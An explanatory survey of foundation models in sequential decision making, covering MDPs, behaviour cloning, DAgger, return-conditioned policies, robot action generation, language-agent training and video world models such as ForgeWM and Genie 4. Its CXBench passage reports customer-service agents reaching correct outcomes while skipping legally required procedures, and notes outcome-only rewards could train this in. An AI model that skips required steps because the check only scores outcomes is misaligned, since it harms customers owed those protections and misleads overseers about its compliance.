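# Foundation models as agents and as environments: generation and representation in sequential decision making

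## Decisions over time and the parts a pretrained model can play

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data, such as web text, images or video, and then adapted to many tasks. Sequential decision making is the study of problems in which each choice changes the situation in which the next is made, such as playing chess, steering a robot arm or settling a customer's complaint. Until the early 2020s the two fields had little contact. Decision-making researchers mostly trained a new system for each task, which could take a lot of computation. In *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023) cite the example of a system that needs seven GPU-days of play to learn a single Atari game, although the web is full of articles and videos on playing Atari games.

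Their survey groups the uses of pretrained models into three categories. A model can generate either behaviour or the world's response to it. It can supply representations, which are internal features that another component uses to infer states, actions or rewards. A large language model can also replace the entire agent or the entire environment, since a dialogue already alternates between actions and replies. The categories overlap a good deal, and a little probability theory explains why.

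### The decision process

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to each step, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

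*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which an agent handles cases such as refund requests at an online shop, using the shop's software tools and talking to a customer played by a language model. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes the state, actions, transitions and reward in this decision problem. The state consists of the order database and the customer's situation, which includes who they are, what they want and how far the conversation has got. An action is either a tool call or a message to the customer. Tools change the database by fixed rules, while the customer's replies vary from run to run. The reward is 1 if the database ends up as the annotators say it should and the agent has given the customer the required information, and 0 otherwise.

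The agent sees only part of the state. It doesn't know what the customer is thinking, and it sees an order only after looking it up. The problem is therefore a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds a rule for what the agent observes in each state. The agent has to choose each action based on its past observations and actions.

A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has seen into a probability for each possible action. Running a policy until the episode ends produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step that came before it. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after four steps adds 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, to the return, so the same reward adds more when it arrives earlier.

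Designers choose the reward, and their choice can greatly affect how well an agent appears to perform. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports that frontier models now routinely pass more than 80% of the benchmark's retail, airline and telecom tasks on the first attempt. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, and scored the outcome separately from whether the agent followed the required procedure. Across seven models, 69.3% of runs reached the right outcome, but only 13.8% also followed the procedure, for instance by giving a bank customer a legally required notice before filing a dispute. The final database is the same with or without the notice, so a reward based only on the database gives full marks either way.

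### One distribution, several roles

The probability of any sequence factors into a chain of conditional probabilities. Yang and colleagues apply this to a trajectory τ, taking the parts of each step in the order state, action, reward:

p(τ) = ∏ₜ T(sₜ | past) · π(aₜ | past, sₜ) · R(rₜ | past, sₜ, aₜ)

Here "past" stands for everything recorded before step t. T is the environment term, π the policy term and R the reward term. Where the agent sees only observations, read o for s. A two-step refund episode, with invented probabilities, looks like this:

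| Step | Environment term | Policy term | Reward term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Customer asks for a refund on headphones: 0.5 | Agent looks up the order: 0.8 | Reward is 0: 1.0 |
| 1 | Record shows delivery ten days ago: 0.6 | Agent issues the refund: 0.9 | Reward is 1: 0.95 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The last reward term is below 1 because one in twenty such customers actually wanted an exchange. The whole episode has probability 0.30 × 0.72 × 0.95, or about 0.21. If the agent instead looks up the order only 40% of the time, the policy column drops to 0.36 and the episode's probability to about 0.10, while the other two columns stay the same. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, training a model to assign high probability to recorded trajectories amounts to fitting the three terms side by side.

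A single sequence model that has learned from such records can therefore act as a policy, act as an environment, or provide a representation. If we give it the transcript up to the customer's request and sample the next action, it acts as a policy and picks the look-up with probability 0.8. If we then append the look-up and sample what comes next, it acts as an environment and returns that order record with probability 0.6. We can also run the transcript through the network without sampling and use the activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute, as a representation.

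Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that the same distribution can also be split in the other order, by first predicting the next observation and then inferring the action that led to it (inverse dynamics). In the refund case, the record appears only after a look-up, so the chance of seeing it next is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Once it has appeared, the chance that the agent looked it up is 1, so the product is again 0.48. For a language model, the order of observations and actions in the training text determines which split is used. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tabulate eleven pretraining objectives for decision making, most of which differ only in which parts of the trajectory the model is given and which it must predict.

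Wu, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Trajectory Models for Prediction, Representation, and Control*, tested this on simulated walking robots and a simulated robot hand. They hid random pieces of trajectories and trained a network to fill them in. They then used the same weights as a policy, a predictor of the next state and an inverse model by changing what they hid. The network mostly matched or beat versions trained for a single job. As a policy, it averaged 78.7 on nine locomotion datasets, against 77.6 for CQL, a specialised reinforcement learning method. Its features also sped up the training of a conventional learner. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, treats such sharing as attractive because each mode provides a training signal for the others, but warns that a network that has learned to infer actions from the future must not receive the future when it runs as a policy.

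A model may still be better at some roles than others. Yang and colleagues note that a policy that copies its data needs near-expert data. A model of the world instead needs wide coverage, including of mistakes, because a record of a botched refund is good evidence of what happens after one. Liu and colleagues add that a model can produce realistic next frames of video without producing sensible behaviour. Zhu cautions that ordinary text pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long stretches.

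### Generation and representation

Generation means drawing a sample, such as an action, a web page or a video frame, from the distribution a model has learned. A representation is the vector of features that the model computes from its input, and using it involves no sampling. For example, to decide whether a customer qualifies for a refund, one can have the model write an answer, or train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict the answer from the model's activations. The evidence, nearly all of it from images, indicates that how well a model generates is related to how useful its representations are, but that a model can be good for either purpose without being good for the other.

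Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, explain how a model can reproduce images well and still have poor features. A network trained to reproduce its input is penalized for every wrong pixel, so it first learns whatever accounts for most of the variation between pixels, and much of that has little to do with what the picture shows. They filtered a set of small labelled photographs down to the components that explain 90% of the pixel variance, and a classifier trained on the result reached 45% accuracy. With only the components that explain the least variance, which together account for 20% of it, accuracy was 55%. In another test, networks with the same reconstruction error ranged from 50% to almost 90% in classification accuracy. These results don't show that generative models in general learn poor features, because reconstruction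 is a narrower skill than generation, and they also prove that hiding parts of the input during training helps.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same image of a skull. One came from an open-ended search that grew the network in stages, and the other from ordinary gradient training. At the level of individual neurons, the first builds the skull from reusable parts, while the second holds the same information in fragments that interfere with each other. The paper only hypothesizes that large models share this flaw.

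Conversely, features that are good for recognising a dog can leave out where each hair lies, but a generator has to place every hair. In *RAE-AR* (2026), a study of step-by-step image generators, plugging strong recognition encoders straight into the generator gave poor images. Keeping more detail doesn't guarantee better generation, either. *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) compares two pretrained encoders, MAE and DINOv2. Images were reconstructed more faithfully from MAE's features, but generation worked substantially better with DINOv2's.

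The gap between generation and representation may be closing. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports good generation and good reconstruction from one frozen encoder with a trained decoder, though each worked best at a different setting. In *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026), image generators with features closer to a recognition encoder's produced better images. This is only a correlation, so a model could still generate well while its knowledge is hard to read out.

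### Planning, imitation and reinforcement learning

Planning means using a model of the environment to compare courses of action before taking one. In a deterministic problem with known dynamics f, the planner looks for the actions that maximise the total reward, subject to sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). Chess programs can do this because the rules of chess supply f exactly. A refund agent would have to predict how the customer will react to each possible message. Because predictions can be wrong, planners often carry out only the first action, observe the result and plan again, which is called model predictive control.

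Imitation learning needs no model of the environment and no reward. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy on an expert's decisions by minimising the average of −log π(a | s). If the expert looked up the order and the policy gave that action probability 0.8, the loss is 0.22; at probability 0.4, it is 0.92. Much of the method's appeal is that language models already train on this loss. But the loss does nothing to make the policy better than the expert, and it trains the policy to copy any mistakes in the demonstrations.

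Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return by trial and error. Policy-gradient methods run the policy, then raise the probability of actions that did better than expected and lower that of the rest. Value-based methods estimate the expected return of each action in each state and choose the action with the highest estimate. Both can produce a policy that outperforms a demonstrator, or learn one without demonstrations, but they need a great many episodes, and some of these would do harm in the real world, such as refunding the wrong people or dropping glassware. Offline variants learn from a fixed log of past episodes. Model-based variants first learn a model of the dynamics, then use it to plan or to train the policy.

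### Compounding error

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting 100 steps in a row right. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that the longest task an agent with accuracy p per step can finish with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With s set at 50%, this length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. Gains that look negligible on short tests can therefore make a large difference on long tasks.

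The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and fatal. Real agents break all three assumptions, and can do better or worse than the formula predicts as a result. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on situations the expert got into, but the policy then has to act in situations created by its own actions. One mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where another mistake is more likely. Sinha and colleagues measured something similar in language models. They gave the models a number for each word in a list and had them add one word's number to a running total each turn, so the task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns even for Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller open models. Planting wrong totals in the history reduced later accuracy further,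 including in larger models. Models trained to reason before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

An agent can also recover from a mistake, for example by reading an error message and reversing a refund, so a mistake does not always mean failure. It is less clear how well models can catch their own mistakes without an outside signal like that message. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of work on long tasks, reports mixed results, including a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest model corrected 16.7%. The 37% figure illustrates the arithmetic but is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

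The same arithmetic applies to a model that simulates the environment, because each predicted observation becomes part of the input to the next prediction. If the agent and the simulated environment are each correct on 99% of steps, and their errors are independent, the chance of 100 steps without an error by either is about 13%.

### Where the views part

Some researchers would build capable agents by having the model generate actions, because actions are what the task requires and there is a huge amount of behaviour to learn from in text and demonstrations. Others would have the model generate the environment, as text or video, so that an agent can practise there before acting in the real world. A third group would have the model predict only the features of what comes next, because they think most pixels don't affect any decision. The factorisation allows a single system to combine these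 uses, but researchers disagree about which one it should mainly rely on.

Some questions concern what competence requires. Must an agent that acts well already contain a model of its environment, whether or not anyone trained it to have one? If it plans, does it need predicted images, or are predicted features enough? Should its rewards also come from features, or from another model's judgement? Other questions concern whether skills learned in a generated environment, and test results obtained there, carry over to other environments. The questions that bear most directly on safety are whether agents act on what they represent, and whether an overseer learns more from an agent's text, its internal states or its predicted outcomes.

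## The case for having the model generate actions

Language models first learn to write by predicting the next word of human text, and then improve through reinforcement learning on what they write. Many researchers want to build agents the same way. They would convert recorded behaviour into tokens, the units a language model reads and produces, and train one large network to predict the actions. The network would then act by sampling from its predictions, and improve by trial and error.

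*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) argues that using a single model spares engineers from designing a policy for every domain and lets the model learn from any data that can be written as a sequence. Reed and colleagues also expected the model to keep improving with scale, because general methods that use computation well have tended to overtake specialised ones. Yang and colleagues add that behaviour carries over between tasks, since "move left" means much the same thing in a video game and on a robot. Liu and colleagues share the ambition but worry about the data, because demonstrations are expensive to collect and decision problems vary more than language tasks, which all produce text.

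### Turning behaviour into tokens

When an action is a piece of text, such as a call to a shop's refund tool, it consists of several tokens y₁ to yₙ, and the behaviour-cloning loss is an average over them:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the transcript so far. If the expert is another language model, its output often includes reasoning as well as the action. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, points out that this loss weights every token equally, whether it belongs to the action or to filler in the reasoning. If the expert writes 200 tokens of reasoning and then a 10-token tool call, the call gets less than 5% of the weight, although only the call changes anything in the shop.

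Other kinds of data need converting first. Reed and colleagues' model Gato, which DeepMind built in 2022, turned almost everything into integers. Words became numbers below 32,000 and button presses numbers below 1,024. Joint angles and torques were continuous, so the designers squeezed each one into the range from −1 to 1 and sorted it into one of 1,024 bins. Images became sequences of 16 × 16-pixel patches. An episode could then be laid out like a document, with an observation, a separator, an action and the next observation. The loss was

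L = −Σₗ m(l) log p(sₗ | s₁ … sₗ₋₁)

where m(l) is 1 if token l is text or a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. Gato therefore took in camera images and game screens but never had to predict them.

Gato, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, used one set of weights to reach at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 simulated control tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. The single-game agents that produced its Atari training data still played better, and Reed and colleagues suggested that a larger model or offline reinforcement learning might close the gap. Gato showed that one network could learn hundreds of policies, but gave little evidence that learning them together improves each one.

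### Why copied errors can grow with the square of the horizon

Errors compound in behaviour cloning because a mistake can take the policy into situations the expert never encountered. In the worst case described in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a policy that errs with probability ε in situations the expert encountered can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps.

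The square comes from multiplying the number of chances to make a first mistake by the number of steps that mistake can spoil, both of which grow with T. Suppose a policy errs once in 1,000 steps and never recovers. Over a 100-step task, it has about a 10% chance of making a mistake, and a mistake spoils about 50 steps on average, so the policy averages about 5 bad steps per episode. Over a 200-step task, it averages about 19, nearly four times as many. A policy that recovered at once would average 0.1 bad steps on the shorter task and 0.2 on the longer one.

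Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). It runs the current policy, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the policy reached, adds those answers to the training data, retrains and repeats. The training data then includes situations caused by the policy's own mistakes, so the policy can learn how to recover from them. Its expected loss beyond the expert's falls to about uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a refund agent sends a confusing message, the expert can clear it up in a turn or two, so u is small. If a robot drops a glass, no later action helps, so u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

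The error of a cloned policy does not always grow quadratically with episode length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which language models also use. Summed over an episode, this loss is the negative log-probability that the policy makes all of the expert's choices, so minimizing it fits the policy to whole trajectories. A longer demonstration also contains more decisions to learn from, which lowers the error per step and offsets the larger number of steps at which the clone can make mistakes. The paper proved that the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on episode length if an episode's total reward stays within a fixed range, the expert is deterministic, and the model uses the same parameters at every step and can represent the expert. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game,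 longer episodes did not make the clone worse relative to the expert.

These conditions matter in practice because many language agents learn from another model, and that model makes mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an expert that takes a random wrong action some fraction of the time. If a learner only has recordings of this expert, the number it needs to match the expert without the noise grows exponentially with the horizon. When one action in ten is noise, only about 0.5% of 50-step recordings are free of it. If the learner can query the same noisy expert about the situations it reaches itself, the number of queries it needs grows only polynomially. Querying also had an advantage in experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, where the teacher's answers were deliberately made noisier.

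Robots face a separate difficulty because their actions are continuous, so a clone is nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a physical system that is stable by itself. The cause is feedback between the system and the imperfect policy. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies: having the policy commit to several actions at a time, and collecting demonstrations that stray from the expert's usual path. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the usual argument for the first remedy, which is that a robot that carries out ten actions per prediction makes only ten decisions in 100 steps. However, such a robot reacts later to surprises.

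So the square law is a worst case, and how close a cloned policy comes to it depends mostly on the data and on how much error the task tolerates. *Physical AI* concludes that a policy with low error on recorded demonstrations may still fail when it runs. It also notes that cloning human demonstrations has solved some tasks on which the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison failed.

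### Asking for a high return

Cloning everything in a mixed log of good and bad episodes gives a mixed policy. Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, introduced, keeps the bad episodes but tells the model how well each one went. Before every state, the training data contains the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end:

(R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …), with loss −Σₜ log π(aₜ | history, sₜ, R̂ₜ)

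The user enters a high target return, and the model generates the action that usually went with such a return. After each step, the program lowers the target by the reward received. Chen and colleagues proposed this as a replacement for conventional reinforcement learning, which can become unstable because it estimates the value of one state from its estimate of the next.

On standard simulated locomotion datasets, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for CQL, a value-based method, and 46.4 for plain cloning. On Atari it was competitive with CQL in three of four games, but in Qbert it scored 15.4 to CQL's 104.2. Chen and colleagues also found that cloning only the best episodes often did about as well when data was plentiful, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from selecting good episodes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method's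 central limitation as difficulty with stitching, which means joining the good first half of one episode to the good second half of another when no single logged episode was good throughout.

Return conditioning has a more basic flaw when luck affects the outcome. Suppose that action A always pays 1, while action B pays 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. A log of 1,000 episodes might look like this:

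| Episodes | Number | Recorded return | Average for that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 900 | 1 | 1 |
| Action B, lucky | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Action B, unlucky | 95 | 0 | 0.5 |

Someone who wants the best result asks the model for a return of 10. All five episodes with that return contain action B, so the model picks B every time. Its average return is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, half of A's. More data doesn't help, because the model already estimates correctly which action people took when they got 10, but the best choice depends on each action's average return.

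Asking for a lower return does not always avoid this problem. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example in which a safe action always earns a reward of 1, while a gamble sometimes earns 1 but averages −2.5. A third of the episodes that returned 1 used the gamble, so a model asked for 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. They prove that a policy trained this way can reliably reach a target only if knowing the target would not change the odds of what the environment does next. The problem did not show up on the standard benchmarks because Atari games and simulated walking robots are close to deterministic. Conversations are less predictable, so a refund agent that imitates its five-star calls may be copying what it said to customers who were already in a good mood.

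Labeling each episode with something the agent controls fixes the problem. In the table, the average in the last column replaces the recorded return as the label. The highest label is then 1, and a model given that label as its target picks A.

In longer tasks nobody knows beforehand which part of a result was luck, so Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, learns to separate luck from the effect of the agent's actions. One network sorts episodes into groups, and another uses the group label to help predict the environment's next state. Training favours group labels that help predict the agent's actions and penalises those that help predict the environment's response. The penalty discourages a group such as "B, lucky", which would reveal the payout. ESPER then labels each episode with its group's average return. On a scale where the best possible policy averages 1.0, ESPER raised the score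 from −0.02 to 1.0 on the gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 on Connect Four against a randomised opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. CQL scored 1.0, 0.61 and 0.70 on the same tasks.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) states the same requirement in terms of information. Its policy conditions on a learned summary z of the future, and the training objective requires z to add no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and current action provide. When the policy runs, the method samples many values of z, estimates the average return for each, and conditions the policy on the one with the highest estimate.

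### Generating robot actions

When actions are continuous, the designer must also choose what the network should output. Suppose half of the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1). A network trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average, 0, which leads straight into the obstacle.

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, solved this by generating actions in the way that image generators make pictures. They take a demonstrated sequence of actions A, add random noise ε, and train a network to work out the noise from the noisy sequence, the current observation O and the noise level k:

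L = ‖ε − ε_θ(O, A + ε, k)‖²

To act, the robot starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes the predicted noise until a usable sequence of actions remains. On a task with two ways around a block, left and right, the policy learned both and committed to one in each run. Different starting noise can lead to different routes. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence, looks again and generates a new one. Across 15 tasks, the method improved on earlier ones by 46.9% on average.

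A vision-language-action model, or VLA, combines this kind of output with web-scale pretraining. Its developers take a network that has learned from images and text and fine-tune it to produce robot actions. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) traces the line from RT-2, which established that web knowledge transfers to robot control, to the open model OpenVLA and then to π0. The π0 family uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion. Training picks a random t between 0 and 1, blends the demonstrated actions a with noise ε, and teaches the network v the direction from the actions to the noise:

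L = ‖v_θ(tε + (1 − t)a, t | o) − (ε − a)‖²

To generate actions, the robot starts from noise and follows this direction backwards.

The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge shows how far such policies have come in simulation. It has 100 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, with 200 human demonstrations of each, about 1,950 hours in total. A completed task scores 1, and an incomplete one scores the fraction of its goals the robot achieved. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, trained a single VLA based on π0.5 on all 100 tasks. On the 50 tasks carried over from 2025, their score rose from 0.260 to 0.371, after a year spent mostly on longer and more efficient training. This fits the argument from scale, although the average over all 100 tasks was only 0.392.

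The team also tried GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, as a coding agent that controlled the robot by calling observation and motion tools. On 14 tasks it averaged 0.639, against 0.108 for the VLA. The comparison favors Astra somewhat, because the team chose tasks on which Astra had already done better in trials and started each of its episodes from a saved practice session, but a sixfold gap is still large. The combined entry scored 0.446, completed 27.3% of the tasks in full and came ninth.

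Astra's result supports having a model generate actions, but it weakens the case for collecting ever more robot demonstrations to train one. On some tasks, a model with general training and practice using tools beat a specialist VLA trained on all 20,000 episodes. The tools may account for part of the difference, because the VLA had to output joint movements directly.

### Language agents and reinforcement learning

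van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define a language agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the prompts, runs the tools and keeps track of the state. The model writes some reasoning and a tool call, the harness runs the call and appends the result to the transcript, and the loop continues until the model declares the task finished.

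There are several ways to train such an agent, and Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write them as versions of one objective. Each method raises the average of w(s, a) · log π(a | s), and the methods differ in where the situations s and the actions a come from and in the weight w:

| Method | Situations | Actions | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The teacher's | The teacher's | 1 |
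| DAgger | A mixture, increasingly the agent's own | The teacher's | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | The agent's own | The agent's own | Higher if the teacher rates the action likelier than the agent does |
| Reinforcement learning | The agent's own | The agent's own | How much better the action did than expected |

Reinforcement learning directly addresses the cause of compounding errors because the agent practises in the situations its own actions create. It is also the only method in the table whose weight depends on whether the task succeeded. The other methods train the agent to imitate its teacher, including the teacher's mistakes.

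The weakness of reinforcement learning is its sparse feedback. Software tasks, for example, often give one signal at the end, based on whether the program passes its tests. A common approach is to run the same task several times and compare the results. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25. In the simplest version, every action in a successful attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and every action in a failed one gets −0.25, even if the action was sensible. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing. Developers therefore usually start with cloning, so that the agent succeeds at least some of the time.

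Li and colleagues' version of DAgger is meant to give detailed feedback in the right situations. Either the agent or a stronger teacher, chosen at random, acts at each turn of an episode. The teacher acts less often as training goes on, and at every turn the agent learns from what the teacher would have done. They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real problems in software projects. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3% of the problems and one with 8 billion solved 29.8%. On-policy distillation, the best alternative, scored 3.9 and 3.6 points lower. These models are small, so the results compare training methods and don't show what the best agents can do, such as the frontier models that now pass most of τ-bench.

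Reinforcement learning improves whatever the reward measures. In Yu and colleagues' customer-service tests, most of the runs that reached the right outcome did not follow the required procedure. Training an agent on the outcome alone would not reward it for following the procedure, and might make it do so less often if the procedure takes extra steps.

### Doing without a model of the environment

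None of these methods requires anyone to build a model that predicts what the environment will do, and supporters count this as a major advantage. The reason lies in the factorisation of a trajectory, where only the policy terms depend on the policy's parameters θ, so

∇θ log p(τ) = Σₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | history, sₜ)

A model can be trained to generate actions without knowing how likely each of the environment's responses was. Reinforcement learning needs episodes sampled from the environment, while behavior cloning needs only recorded ones.

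Chen and colleagues found that training Decision Transformer to predict states and returns as well as actions did not improve it. An earlier diffusion planner had generated actions and future states together, but Chi and colleagues had their policy generate only actions, given the observation. This change made the policy faster and its actions more accurate. On this view, a robot can pick up a cup without predicting how the light will fall on it, and a refund agent can choose a good reply without predicting the customer's exact words.

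On this view, an agent needs no separate, explicit model of its environment, but reinforcement learning still requires an environment to practise in. For robots, this is usually a simulator that people built by hand, and for a refund agent it is either real customers or imitations of them. ESPER trains a predictor of the next state to filter out luck, although the finished policy runs without it. Some recent robot policies make more use of prediction. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), π0.7, a successor to π0.5, works toward images of intermediate goals that a world model produces, and "world action models" jointly predict actions and the resulting changes in the scene. Even a policy that was not trained to predict its environment may have learned to do so internally, and some theorists argue that any sufficiently general agent must have.

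## The case for having the model generate the environment

Real environments are poor places for an agent to practise because its mistakes can do harm and a robot can practise only as fast as its arm moves. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin et al., 2026) adds that even testing a finished robot policy takes real hardware and people to run it. Virtual worlds avoid the damage, but somebody has to build them. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2, a model that generates playable worlds, the company wrote that a shortage of rich and varied environments had held back the training of general agents.

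Many researchers would therefore train a model on the environment term of the factorisation, so that it can generate what follows from any action. An agent could use the model to predict the damage from a risky action without causing it, compare several plans before committing to one, practise continuously, and face rare emergencies on demand. Its developers could also test it in the generated environment. Engineers already build simulators by hand for some of these purposes, but Mei and colleagues explain that physics engines simplify the laws of motion in order to run fast enough, struggle with soft objects such as cloth, and need people to prepare the objects in each scene. A video model can instead learn how a towel folds from recordings of people folding towels.

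The drawback is that a learned environment is not guaranteed to follow the rules of the real one. Mei and colleagues report that objects in generated videos still appear, vanish or change shape in physically impossible ways. The harm from these errors depends largely on how long an agent relies on the model's predictions before it observes the real world again.

### How a video model becomes an environment

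An ordinary video generator produces a whole clip at once, and each frame can depend on later ones, so a user cannot intervene halfway through. *SonoWorld* (2026), a simulator for handling an ultrasound probe, must produce the next images as soon as the operator moves the probe. An interactive model therefore has to generate video in short blocks, each depending only on earlier blocks and the latest action.

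Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ForgeWM*, describe such a model for the game Minecraft. They start from an existing video generator and train it on 40,000 clips of play, with the keyboard and mouse input for every frame. The finished model runs in a cycle:

1. An encoder compresses every four frames of video into one latent frame, a much smaller grid of numbers that a decoder can turn back into pictures.
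2. The program matches the player's input to the latent frames it should affect. Keys are either up or down while mouse movement is continuous, so the two enter the network by separate routes.
3. Starting from noise, the network produces the next three latent frames, which correspond to 12 frames of video. It uses the opening image, the history so far and the player's input.
4. The decoder turns the result into pictures.
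5. The program adds the new latent frames to the history, and the cycle starts again.

The network learns the third step by flow matching, as the π0 robot policies do, but with latent frames in place of robot actions.

Feeding the model's output back in as input recreates the main weakness of behaviour cloning. During this training the history is real footage, but when the model runs, the history is its own output. A smudge in one block becomes part of the input to the next, where it can grow. To remedy this, ForgeWM spends the last stage of training continuing from video it generated itself, an approach that resembles DAgger.

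When the model has generated the preceding frames itself, there is no recorded correct next frame to train on, so training compares the model's video with real video instead. Each training step adds noise to a clip the model generated and gives the noisy clip to two other networks, which each predict the clean version. The first network learned from real play and stays fixed, while the second keeps learning from the model's own clips. Where their predictions differ, the generated video differs from real video, and the training step moves the model towards the first network's prediction.

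Speed matters as well, because a player or an agent has to wait for each block. Removing noise normally takes many small steps, so developers train the network to do it in a few large ones. With four steps per block, ForgeWM generates about 32 frames a second, and with one step about 72. However, new input enters only once per block, or about six times a second even at the higher speed. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* that a high frame rate can make an environment look more responsive than it is. Speed can also reduce picture quality. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) notes that GameNGen, a model that imitates an existing video game, reached 50 frames a second with worse images.

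An environment also has to respond correctly to what the agent does. Li and colleagues tested ForgeWM by starting from the same frame and pressing opposite keys, such as left and right. The camera moved in the correct direction in 95% to 97% of cases, depending on the version, while accuracy for mouse movements was 78% to 83%. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, argues that such tests matter more than realism, because a convincing video is useless to a robot if it shows the result of a different action. Yang and colleagues point out that a world model also needs to learn from mistakes. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares nine ways of feeding robot commands into the same video model, and trains all nine on actions an expert would not take as well as on demonstrations.

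Although ForgeWM was trained on its own output, its image still degraded in some 22-second runs. The blocks in the Minecraft landscape gradually lost their structure, or patches of false colour spread across the image.

Scenes can also change because the model can use only a limited history. When a player leaves a place and comes back, the model may have to generate it again. *Matrix-Game 3.5* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by storing small patches of past frames. The program uses the camera's position and a map of distances to work out where each patch lies in three-dimensional space, and then where it should appear in the new view. If two patches land on the same spot, the program keeps the nearer one. The network fills in parts of the scene that the camera has never shown. The system runs at up to 20 frames a second on a single graphics processor and supports about a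 minute of interaction.

Such a memory works best for things that stay put. Matrix-Game 3.5 stores moving characters separately. Wu and colleagues explain in their video survey that this keeps the network from treating an object's old positions as extra objects. They add that remembering what the camera saw is different from tracking what has happened since. A stored patch shows a kettle as it was when the camera turned away, even though the water might have boiled since then.

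### Genie 4

The most prominent current example of a generated environment is Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, released in late October 2026. A user describes a scene or supplies an image, then moves through the world as the model generates it. The user can also change the world in plain language as it runs, such as by adding a character or changing the weather. It is Google's first real-time world model that generates sound, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). Only selected testers could use it at launch, but Google has since opened it to developers and some subscribers.

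Genie 4 relies on several of Google's Gemini models. Gemini Omni ties the simulation to how things look and behave in the real world, while others interpret the user's requests and plan the events that should follow. In a robotics demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. The captions describe what should happen without specifying how each joint should move, so the demonstration illustrates the plan but is weak evidence that a robot could carry it out.

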